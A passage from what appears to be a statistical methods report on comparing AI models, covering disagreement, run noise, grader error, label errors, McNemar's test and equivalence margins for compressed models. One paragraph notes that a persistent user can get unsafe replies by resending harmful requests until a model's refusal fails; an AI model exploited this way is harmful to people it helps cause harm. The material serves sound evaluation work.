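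In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that models shared weaknesses on harder material. Their benchmark, SDE, has 1,125 questions grouped by research task, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. They compared GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of the strongest models of 2025. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' task scores was above 0.8, so the models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that a majority vote among models would help little on the hardest questions.

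These correlations compare scores on groups of questions, so they don't show that the models made identical errors. Two models could each get five of ten questions right in every group without getting any of the same questions right. Correlations were also lower in materials science. The clearest result for individual questions comes from a set of 22 about making metal-organic frameworks, a kind of porous crystal. All four models made the same mistake on four of them. Song and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was only slightly better overall than OpenAI's earlier model o3, but worse by more than 7.5 percentage points on eight research tasks. A customer who upgraded because of the overall score could have lost accuracy on the one task that mattered to them.

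The lowest disagreement comes from a study of simpler models, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). It used data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend after release. Singh and Castillo produced 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules drawn at random agreed on 91% of people on average, so mean pairwise disagreement was 9%. All 78 rules gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, so ambiguity was a little over 30%.

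Singh and Castillo compare the disagreement they observed with the worst case. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average failure rate e, the total number of disagreements is largest when about the same number of models are wrong about each person. With many models, mean pairwise disagreement can then reach about 2e(1 − e), the same as for independent failures. The rules that the search started from were wrong about roughly 35% of people in the test. If the 78 rules did about as badly, their disagreement could have reached 46%, five times what Singh and Castillo observed.

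The rules gave quite different weights to the facts about each person, so they were not near-copies of one another. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cutoff. But the rules had a common design, unlike language models from different companies. All 78 were linear and used the same facts, and Singh and Castillo required them to have similar error rates across groups and never to raise a person's risk for progress in rehabilitation. They suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement. They also did not search for a rule that would reverse each person's prediction, as Marx and colleagues did, so the true ambiguity may be higher.

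### How shared errors and large disagreement can both hold

Part of the apparent conflict arises because the two measures cover different sets of items. The rate at which models give the same wrong answer covers only items that both fail, while disagreement covers the whole test. On the invented safety test, model B fails on 20 of the 50 requests that A fails, or 40%, but on only 30 of the 950 that A handles safely, or 3.2%. B is therefore nearly 13 times as likely to fail on a request that A fails as on one that A handles safely, but the two models still disagree on 60 requests.

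Item response theory helps to explain why such results are common. Take two models with the same ability, and suppose that their outcomes on any one item are otherwise independent. If each has probability P of passing, they disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). For an item with a discrimination of 2, the formula gives:

| Item's difficulty | Each model passes | Both fail | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
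| 2 units below the models' ability | 98% | 0.03% | 3.5% |
| Equal to their ability | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 units above their ability | 2% | 96% | 3.5% |

Most shared failures come from hard items and most disagreement comes from borderline ones, so models tested on many of both will often fail together and often disagree. Consistent with this, most conflicts between Singh and Castillo's scoring rules occur near the cutoff.

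The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the test as well as on the models. If a developer removes the borderline items, leaving only very easy and very hard ones, two equally able models will seem almost interchangeable. As models improve, items that were too hard become borderline and then easy, so a disagreement rate measured on older models is a poor guide to newer ones.

Difficulty explains only part of the disagreement. If it were the only cause, chance would decide the outcomes on borderline items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not have recognized models by their failures. The 43 prompts on which only the Gemma models failed also suggest weaknesses specific to that family. The 60 requests on which A and B disagree could therefore include both borderline cases, whose outcomes might change with another wording, and requests that one model reliably handles worse than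 the other. A single run with one wording per request cannot show how many there are of each.

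## Separating real differences from noise in runs, graders and labels

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of 1,000 items. Model A always fails on the same 50 items and model B always fails on a different 50, so they disagree on 100 items, or 10%. Suppose instead that both models have an independent 5% chance of failing on every item. They will disagree on about 95 items, or 9.5%. The two cases look almost the same after one run, but only the first pair of models really differs, since the second pair could be two copies of one model.

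Running each model a second time distinguishes the two cases. *Self-disagreement* is the share of items on which two runs of the same model have different outcomes. It is zero in the first case, because each model fails on the same items every time. It is 9.5% in the second, the same as the disagreement between the two models.

### Subtracting the noise

Take a single item, and let p be the probability that A fails on it in any one run and q the probability that B does. If the runs are independent, A and B disagree with probability

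p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the first expression leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². Averaging over all the items gives the correction:

mean of (p − q)² = disagreement between the models − average self-disagreement

A developer therefore has to run every item at least twice on each model. It compares A's two runs with each other, does the same for B, then compares each of A's runs with each of B's and averages those four results. Suppose the developer in the invented example does this and finds that A and B still disagree on an average of 60 requests, while A's two runs differ on 20 and B's on 24.

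| | Separate fixed failures | Random failures | A and B, run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the models | 10% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Average self-disagreement | 0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Remainder | 10% | 0% | 3.8% |

Over a third of the disagreement between A and B was noise. The remaining 3.8% could come from 38 requests on which one model always fails and the other never does. It could also come from 59 requests on which one model fails 80% of the time and the other never, since 59 × 0.8² is also about 38. (The estimate has a sampling error of its own, and when two models are truly alike it will sometimes come out slightly below zero.)

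Because the correction squares the difference, it can make intermittent failures look unimportant. Suppose half of the requests are about scams and half about poisons. Model A gives unsafe replies to 10% of scam requests, at random, and never to poison requests, while model B does the reverse. Both have a failure rate of 5%. They disagree on 10% of requests and have an average self-disagreement of 9%, so the correction leaves only 1%. But a user who wants help with a poison will never get it from A and will get it from B in about one try out of ten. A developer can catch this by comparing failure rates within each topic, where there are enough requests for the randomness to average out.

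More runs make the estimate steadier, but the subtraction is still necessary. A developer might run each item n times with each model, compute each model's failure rate on each item, and average the squared differences between the two models' rates. The result would still be too high by the average self-disagreement divided by n. With ten runs each, the identical models in the second case would appear to have a real difference of 0.95%.

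The correction also depends on what varies between runs. With deterministic decoding, a model rarely disagrees with itself, so the correction removes almost nothing, and the accidents of wording described in the previous section stay in the remainder. To count the effects of wording as noise, a developer has to reword each item between runs, and should then compare A's reply to one wording with B's reply to the other. If both replies are to the same wording, any quirk in it that makes both models fail will inflate their agreement, and the subtraction will remove too much.

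### How much outcomes change between runs

In a single-author preprint, *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and a seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict over the 20 runs.

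These percentages overstate self-disagreement, because one odd verdict in 20 is enough for a prompt to count. They can only rise as runs are added, just as ambiguity rises with the number of models. Larsen also reports that, over five runs at a single temperature, the verdict on Llama 3.1 8B changed for 9.5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. If the verdict on a prompt changes at all in five runs, between 40% and 80% of the pairs of runs differ, so Llama's self-disagreement was about 4% to 8% at temperature 0 and 8% to 16% at temperature 1. Some of the verdict changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer, which many safety tests would not count as a change of outcome.

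Any change at temperature 0 is odd, because decoding at that setting should be deterministic. Larsen suggests that small rounding differences in the computer chips may be responsible. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a single run at temperature 0 is free of run noise.

Most of the instability came from a minority of prompts. The least stable were mainly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. One of them drew two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full answers. Larsen treats the most common verdict over the 20 runs as correct and finds that a single run matches it 92.4% of the time, while the majority verdict from three runs matches it 95% of the time. The most common verdict is a reasonable description of a model's typical behaviour, but it is poor at revealing rare failures. For example, a model that explains how to make a poison once in every ten tries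 would count as safe on that request.

In another single-author preprint, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran prompts many more times. One small model, Gemma 3N, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures and failed on 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater then compared four models on about 225 prompts, first with three runs per prompt and then with 20 to 100. Some models with similar scores in the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two in the long one. But the two tests used different scoring rules, and the long one included higher temperatures, so the extra runs may not explain the whole gap.

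If runs are independent, as Broadwater assumes, the expected share of failed runs is the same after one run as after 100. Short tests therefore don't systematically underestimate the average failure rate, although the paper argues that they do. More runs do raise the expected share of prompts with at least one failure. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, three runs have a 6% chance of including a failure and 100 runs have an 87% chance. A short test will therefore miss most of the prompts on which the model fails only occasionally.

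Those prompts matter when users can try again. In the two cases at the start of this section, every model has a 5% failure rate. If a user sends each of the 1,000 requests 20 times, the model that always fails on the same requests gives unsafe replies to 50 of them, while the model that fails at random gives at least one unsafe reply to about 642. A persistent attacker can therefore exploit run noise, even though it should be subtracted when comparing two models.

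### Near-equal scores and repeated success

The strongest current models are less erratic on easy questions, though they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% on the paper's much stricter measure, family pass^4.

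According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family on that measure only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on every attempt would manage this for only 61% of families. The best models did far better, so their errors must have clustered in certain families rather than occurring at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. Random errors would have given it a family score of 70%, but it scored 92.4%.

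The five models were within about two points of one another on single attempts, but their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. So models with nearly equal scores can differ in how their errors are spread as well as in which items they fail. The spread hardly matters to someone who asks each kind of question once, but it matters a great deal to a company that needs an automated task done correctly every time.

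These rates do not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed on it in four attempts. The rates may also become outdated quickly, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports significant progress on the test by leading models within six months. A developer should measure self-disagreement on its own test with its own candidates rather than borrow a figure from these studies.

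The amount of noise also depends on the test. In the item response study from the previous section, regenerating the models' replies changed few outcomes on one safety test and about a quarter of them on another. The 21% disagreement between closely matched models would therefore be mostly real on the first test but could be all noise on the second.

### Random errors by the grader

A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a reply is a failure, and its mistakes can create disagreement between models that behaved alike. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a share r of replies, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The comparison between A and B on an item comes out wrong if the grader errs on exactly one of the two replies. (If it errs on both, the mistakes cancel.) This happens with probability

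s = 2r(1 − r)

The observed disagreement includes the real disagreements that survive grading and the agreements that a mistake turns into disagreements:

observed disagreement = D(1 − s) + (1 − D)s = D(1 − 2s) + s

With an error rate of 5%, s is 9.5%, and the true 6% disagreement between A and B appears as 14.4%. The errors also distort the scores. On average, the grader misses 2.5 of each model's 50 unsafe replies and wrongly marks 47.5 of its 950 safe ones as unsafe. Both models would appear to have about 95 unsafe replies and would fail a threshold of 50.

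Running every item twice removes most of this problem, provided that the grader judges each new reply separately. Random grading errors raise self-disagreement by the same formula, so subtracting average self-disagreement from the disagreement between models cancels the added s. This leaves the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2s, which equals (1 − 2r)². For A and B, the disagreement would be 14.4% and the average self-disagreement 11.3%, leaving 3.1%. Dividing by 1 − 2s, which is 0.81 here, recovers the original 3.8%.

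Real graders rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a grader marks a share f of safe replies as unsafe and a share m of unsafe ones as safe, a true failure probability of p becomes an observed probability of f + (1 − f − m)p. The difference between two models is then multiplied by 1 − f − m, and the remainder after subtraction is multiplied by the square of that factor.

A developer can measure the random part of grader error, without knowing which verdicts are right, by grading the same replies twice. If the errors are independent, the two verdicts differ on a share s of the replies. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026), a short single-author preprint, reports a similar check on a safety-testing tool published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature for its grader, so the grader ran at the provider's default of 1. On items near the borderline,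 up to about half of the verdicts differed over 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. A developer should therefore regrade some replies even at temperature 0, though these seven items can't show how often a grader errs over a whole test because they were all close calls.

### Errors that a grader repeats

Grading the same reply twice doesn't reveal a mistake that the grader makes both times. Such mistakes can also affect two models together, and then the formula for independent errors no longer applies. Suppose an overcautious grader marks every reply to 50 particular requests as unsafe, although A and B handled all of them safely. Both scores rise from 50 to 100, but the models still disagree on 60 requests, because the mistakes add to their shared failures. The correlation between their failures rises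 from 0.37 to 0.67, so the models look more alike than they are. If the grader instead misreads something particular to one model, such as A's habit of opening with a warning, it creates a false difference that more runs won't remove.

Larsen's data include a lasting difference between two graders. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku each judged the same 35,000 or so replies, and only full answers to harmful requests counted as failures. Llama marked 5.6% of the replies as failures and Claude marked 8.3%. They disagreed on 5.8% of replies, about as much as A and B disagree in the invented example. Of the replies that at least one grader marked as a failure, they agreed on only 41%. Random slips would have gone about equally in both directions, but Claude alone marked a reply as a failure nearly three times as often as Llama alone did, because Claude was applying a stricter standard.

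The same grading model can apply different standards when its instructions change. In the preprint *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The versions differed in whether the grader judged each claim or the reply as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

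DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. A change of wording alone, within one combination, moved it by up to 20.1 percentage points. In every combination, the third wording gave the highest rate for five of the six models, so a strict wording tends to raise many models' scores together. But it doesn't raise them equally:

| Grading instructions | GPT-4.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
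|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert role, first wording | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Claim by claim, expert role, third wording | 5.2% | 12.1% |
| Whole reply, expert role, third wording | 5.2% | 17.7% |

A developer using the first version would have found an exact tie, while one using the third wording of the same instructions would have found that Kimi failed more than twice as often. Kimi probably gave more borderline replies, which a lenient grader passes and a strict one does not. With the invented example's 5% limit, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would each have passed under some versions and failed under others. Only MiniMax M2 would have passed under all 12.

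The overall ranking changed less than the scores did. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Most reversals involved models in the middle of the ranking, where the scores were close. Verdicts on copyright requests were by far the most sensitive to the wording, with a range of 39.6 points, while verdicts on harassment never changed. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the experiment can't show which wording was right. A developer could have people check a sample of replies, ideally starting with those where different wordings led to different verdicts.

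### The settings of the test

Before grading, the evaluator chooses how to ask the questions and extract the answers. The preprint *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied four such choices: the prompt template, how the model picks its words, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method. It compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five tests of about 295 items, using up to 48 combinations of settings per test. On every test, at least one pair of models swapped ranks under some combinations.

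On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, one pair of models reversed its usual order in 47.9% of the combinations of settings. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win could have picked settings that put it first.

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Li and colleagues count a reversal no matter how small the score difference, and a few items can make two nearly tied models change places. Some of the effect on TruthfulQA also came from switching between two scoring methods that measure different things. One takes the answer from the text the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. With written answers only, the largest share of reversals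 fell to 36.1%, and with probabilities only it fell to zero. But on the other four tests, reversals persisted even when the scoring method stayed the same.

Li and colleagues found that the effect of the settings varied widely from model to model. Even if a developer gives A and B the same prompt, the difference between them may not hold under another prompt. If the developer knows which settings its product will use, it should test with those. If users can change them, it can treat each combination as a separate run, so that self-disagreement includes the effect of the settings.

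Scores from different software packages are even harder to compare. Li and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B through three common packages with nominally the same settings. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages scored different forms of answer and drew their own samples of questions, so the gap was not random noise. Two models with the same reported score may therefore not be tied if their developers used different packages.

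### Wrong labels

Some tests also need someone to label each item. Suppose a test mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, and a model fails if it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If A refuses a request and B answers it, B fails if the label is "harmful" and A fails if it is "harmless". Correcting a wrong label moves the failure from one model to the other, so their outcomes still differ. If both models refused or both answered, the correction turns two passes into two failures or the reverse. Wrong labels therefore don't change outcome disagreement on such a test, and running the models again won't reveal them.

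Correcting wrong labels can still break a tie. Suppose A and B each had 50 failures on a test of this kind, and an expert finds wrong labels on six of the 60 requests where they disagree. If five of the six had counted against A and one against B, A's total falls to 46 and B's rises to 54. The models still disagree on 60 requests, but B now exceeds the threshold. If three had counted against each model, the corrections would have cancelled out and both totals would have stayed at 50. A ranking can therefore stay the same after many corrections if the wrong labels didn't favour one model, even though each correction changes which model passes that item.

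On a multiple-choice quiz, a wrong answer key usually hides a disagreement between two models rather than reversing which one gets the point. The model that gives the right answer loses the point, and the model that gives a wrong answer gains it only if it chose the option in the key. Otherwise both fail. Two models that knew every answer would both fail each item with a wrong key, and would appear to share a weakness.

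Checking every label can be expensive, but a developer that only wants to know which of two models is better can check far fewer. When each item has only two possible outcomes, the difference between the models' scores depends only on the items where they disagree, so an expert comparing A and B would need to review 60 requests instead of 1,000. To find out whether either model really stays below 50 failures, the expert would also have to review the other 940 or a random sample of them.

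## Estimating disagreement from a limited labelled sample

On a quiz, a program can find the items on which two models differ by comparing their answers, without an answer key, and an expert can then review only those items. Deciding which answer is right requires a *label*, a trusted verdict on the item. Deciding whether the models are equally good also requires labels, because if two models give different answers to 8% of questions, each may be right on half of those, or one may be right on all of them.

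Checking a model's answers against one another is no substitute for labels. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, tested whether each of 21 models gives consistent probabilities. For example, a model that gives an 80% probability that a customer is asking for a refund should give a 20% probability that the customer is not. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for consistency. A dummy model that ignored the text and gave every possible answer the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy of 39.8% was no better than chance.

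### Spending labels where the models differ

A developer with few labels can run both models on many unlabelled items, record where the answers differ, and label a random sample of those. Suppose A and B take a quiz of 10,000 questions that has no answer key, and give different answers to 800. Experts label 400 of the 800. They find that only A is right on 150, only B is right on 130, and both are wrong on 120. This gives two estimates:

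difference in accuracy = 8% × (150 − 130)/400 = 0.4 percentage points in A's favour

outcome disagreement = 8% × (150 + 130)/400 = 5.6%

The first estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 0.33 points, so the true difference could be anything from about 0.3 points in B's favour to 1.1 in A's. If the experts had instead labelled 400 questions picked at random from all 10,000, the models would have differed on only about 32 of them. The standard error would have been 1.2 points, and reducing it to 0.33 would have taken about 5,000 labels.

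The same labels aren't enough to estimate how often either model fails, because each failure rate also depends on the other 9,200 questions, where the models are either both right or both wrong. Based on the labels, A seems to be wrong on about 500 of the 800 questions where the answers differ. If both models are right on all the others, A's failure rate is 5%. If both are wrong on a quarter of the others, it is 28%. Narrowing this range requires labelling a random sample of those other questions.

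On a safety test, the developer can have an automatic grader label each reply as safe or unsafe, since comparing the wording of replies is not enough to show whether A and B disagree. Experts can then check the requests on which the grader's verdicts for the two models differ. They should also check some of the other requests, because the grader may have missed an unsafe reply from one model and so hidden a disagreement.

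*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes software that checks each new version of a model against conditions the user has written. The conditions can refer to the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that differ between them. A condition such as "the new model may change at most 10% of predictions" needs no labels, but a condition on accuracy does. Under a standard worst-case formula, measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes over 46,000 labels. Renggli and colleagues report needing up to 100 times fewer labels for some common conditions. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, but they assume each label takes two seconds, and an expert would need much longer to judge, for example, whether instructions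 for a poison would work.

### Intervals for the amount of disagreement

The 6% disagreement between A and B on the safety test is itself an estimate, from a sample of 1,000 requests. The simplest 95% interval for a disagreement D measured on n items is

D ± 1.96 × √(D(1 − D)/n)

which gives 4.5% to 7.5%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small shares, gives about 4.7% to 7.6%. It contains every true rate for which a result of 60 in 1,000 would be within 1.96 standard errors of what one would expect. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items.

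The simple formula fails when two models never disagree in the sample, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true disagreement rate is D, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n items is (1 − D)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when D is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit. Two models with identical outcomes on 1,000 requests could still disagree on 0.3% of similar requests, or 3,000 in a million.

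### McNemar's test

Statisticians often compare two models on the same items with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model fails and the other passes. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to count against one model as the other, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates how often that many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed disagreements. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version to detect whether changes that make a model cheaper to run have also made it less accurate. According to the paper, individual answers often flip even when nobody has changed the model, so a count of flips alone is poor evidence of lost accuracy.

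Models A and B split their 60 disagreements 30 to 30, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. A split of 3 to 3 or 300 to 300 would give the same p-value. When two models have equal scores, the p-value therefore does not indicate how much they disagree.

A high p-value doesn't show that the models are equally good. With 60 disagreements, the test result is significant at the usual 5% level only when the split is 39 to 21 or more uneven. With a split of 38 to 22, B could give 16 more unsafe replies than A without the difference being significant.

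### How certain an observed tie is

Two models can have the same score on 1,000 items and different true failure rates. To see how different, score each item +1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference between the two observed failure rates. At a tie the average is zero and the variance is simply the share of items that are not 0, which is D. So:

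standard error of the difference at a tie = √(D/n)

For A and B this is √(0.06/1,000), or 0.77 percentage points. The true difference may therefore be about 1.5 points either way, or 15 unsafe replies per 1,000 requests. More disagreement makes a tie less certain, because each disagreement could have gone the other way in another sample. The next table applies the formula to pairs of models that each failed 50 of 1,000 items.

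| Outcome disagreement | Standard error of the difference | 95% range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 points | ±0.6 points |
| 6% | 0.77 points | ±1.5 points |
| 10% | 1.00 points | ±2.0 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever practical, because even unrelated models tend to get the same questions wrong. A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate samples of items. This gives a standard error of √(2e(1 − e)/n), where e is the failure rate, or 0.97 points for A and B. The paired formula gives the same result when D is 9.5%, the disagreement expected if the models failed independently. The mistake matters most for very similar models, and at 1% disagreement it makes the standard error three times too large.

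Some of the uncertainty comes from run noise, which accounted for 2.2 points of the 6% disagreement in the previous section. If the developer averages K runs of each model, D in the formula becomes 3.8% + 2.2%/K. Two runs reduce the standard error from 0.77 to 0.70 points, but getting it below 0.62 requires more items, however many runs the developer averages.

Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

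### Showing that two models are equivalent

A developer that wants to claim equivalence must first declare an equivalence margin m, the largest difference in true failure rates it is willing to ignore. It then tests two hypotheses, that A is worse than B by at least m and that B is worse than A by at least m. If it rejects both, it can claim equivalence. With each test at the 5% level, this means the 90% interval for the difference must lie entirely between −m and m.

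The 90% interval for the difference between A and B extends 1.645 × 0.77, or about 1.3 points, either way. They are therefore equivalent at a margin of 2 points but not at a margin of 1. A margin of 2 points is generous on this test, since models with 50 and almost 70 unsafe replies would count as equivalent. But with 1,000 items and 6% disagreement, even an exact tie is not enough to show equivalence at a margin of 1 point.

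To choose the number of items in advance, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a single-author preprint from August, uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D/m² = 6.18 × D/m²

The 1.645 sets each test at the 5% level. The 0.842 is meant to give 80% *power*, the chance of demonstrating equivalence when the models are truly equal, but the actual power is only about 60%. Both tests have to succeed, and each fails 20% of the time. They never fail together, since one fails when A looks too bad and the other when B does, so one or the other fails about 40% of the time. For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and 6.18 with 8.56.

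The table below shows both versions of the formula at a margin of 2 points, using the typical disagreement Singh found between compressed models and their originals on two well-known tests. The figures in the last column and those for A and B are this report's own calculations.

| Test | Disagreement | Items by Singh's formula (60% power) | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
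| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| Safety test, A and B | 6.0% | 927 | about 1,290 |

GPQA needs only about a third as many items, even though it is the harder test, because the models disagree less on it. But the version Yang and Wang used has only 448 questions, which is too few for a 2-point margin under either formula. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple every figure in the table.

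A developer replacing A with B may only need to show that B is not worse by more than m. This requires only one of the two tests, so 6.18 D/m² items are enough for 80% power if the models are equal. If B is 1 point worse, only 1 point of the 2-point margin is left, and the number of items needed rises from 927 to about 3,700.

### An audit of compressed models

Developers often compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then report that its quality has hardly changed. Singh used public item-by-item records to collect 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median *churn*, Singh's term for the share of items on which the two models' outcomes differed, was 12%, about five times the median change in score of 2.2 points.

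In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as its original. The median churn among these was 7.2%, and only 17 had none. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question geography test, the two models each correctly answered 34 questions that the other missed. McNemar's test correctly gave a p-value of 1, although a third of the outcomes had changed. Exact ties are more likely by chance on such a small test, so the median is a better guide than this case.

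In 71% of the comparisons, the data showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. But the records are not a representative sample of compressed models. Most come from 2023 models that volunteers compressed, and the rest come from one vendor that tested its own releases. Median churn was lower in the vendor's models (4.8%) than in the volunteers' (13.7%).

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None declared a margin in advance or came with item-by-item results. None of the sources reported churn either, so Singh had to assume a figure for every claim. Five claims gave too little information to calculate whether the test was large enough. Of the other 11, ten had enough items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, and the result for the last depended on the assumed churn. The formula's lower power also makes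 this a lenient standard. Outsiders can't check the claims without the item-by-item results, though the audit doesn't show that any of them is false.

The same paper compared two compression methods in a controlled experiment. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh applied them to four models using five different samples, then tested the compressed models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method scored higher depended on the sample. For one model, the two methods scored only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. By Singh's formula, showing that they were equivalent to within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. A developer who picked the higher-scoring method from one run would have been choosing partly by chance.

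### Changes on single items

All the methods so far describe a whole test, but a developer may also want to know which particular items have changed. In a single-author preprint, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows the *reliable change index* from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has improved by more than the error of the measurement. Cacioli gave 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro ten times each to two pairs of models, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. For each question the index is

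(new success rate − old success rate) / S

where S is the typical error in that difference. Cacioli estimates S from how closely one random half of a model's runs matches the other half. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points, but 21% of the questions changed reliably, about half of them for the worse. Qwen's rose by 2.8 points, and 28% changed. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with one run per model at temperature 0. The single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable.

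The word "reliable" is too strong here, because the index uses the same S for every question in a pair. For Llama, a difference of two successes in ten is enough to count as a change. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results over ten runs will differ by two or more about half the time by chance alone. Cacioli considers the method conservative, because estimating S separately for questions of different difficulty classified even more changes as reliable, but that doesn't remove the problem for questions that both versions answer correctly about half the time.

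Cacioli also tested the results by shuffling which version each one came from. In 95% of shuffles, there were at most 229 improvements for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of Llama's 426 changes and Qwen's 560 would give almost exactly the same limits, so the shuffling seems to have kept the number of changes fixed. Like McNemar's test, it could show that changes favoured one version, but not that there were more changes than noise would produce. The paper also reports two incompatible totals for Llama, 426 changes in one place and 591 in another.

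Still, many changes are too large to be noise. The median reliable change for Qwen was nine successes in ten. The results by subject are also more convincing than the results for single questions because they pool many items. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and improved in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and improved in physics, economics and psychology.

A developer who tests items individually also has to account for the number of items tested. At the 5% level, up to 50 of 1,000 unchanged items will, on average, look changed. If one model fails an item in ten out of ten runs and the other fails it in five out of ten, the p-value is about 0.03, which is weak evidence of a real difference when the item is the most striking of 1,000.

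### Items that come in groups

The formulas above assume that items are drawn independently. Many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several wordings of one request. A model that fails one item in a group will probably fail others, so each item adds less information. Miller measured how much this grouping increases the standard error of a score on three tests. The last column of the table below converts those results into the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

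| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |

Comparisons between tied models need a similar correction. For each group, take the number of A's failures minus the number of B's. Then:

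standard error at a tie = √(sum of the squared group differences) / n

Suppose the 1,000 safety requests are really 100 requests in ten wordings each. A alone fails on every wording of three requests, and B alone fails on every wording of three others. The models still disagree on 60 items, but the squared differences per request sum to 6 × 10², or 600. The standard error rises from 0.77 to 2.4 points, and the true difference could be almost 5 points in either direction.

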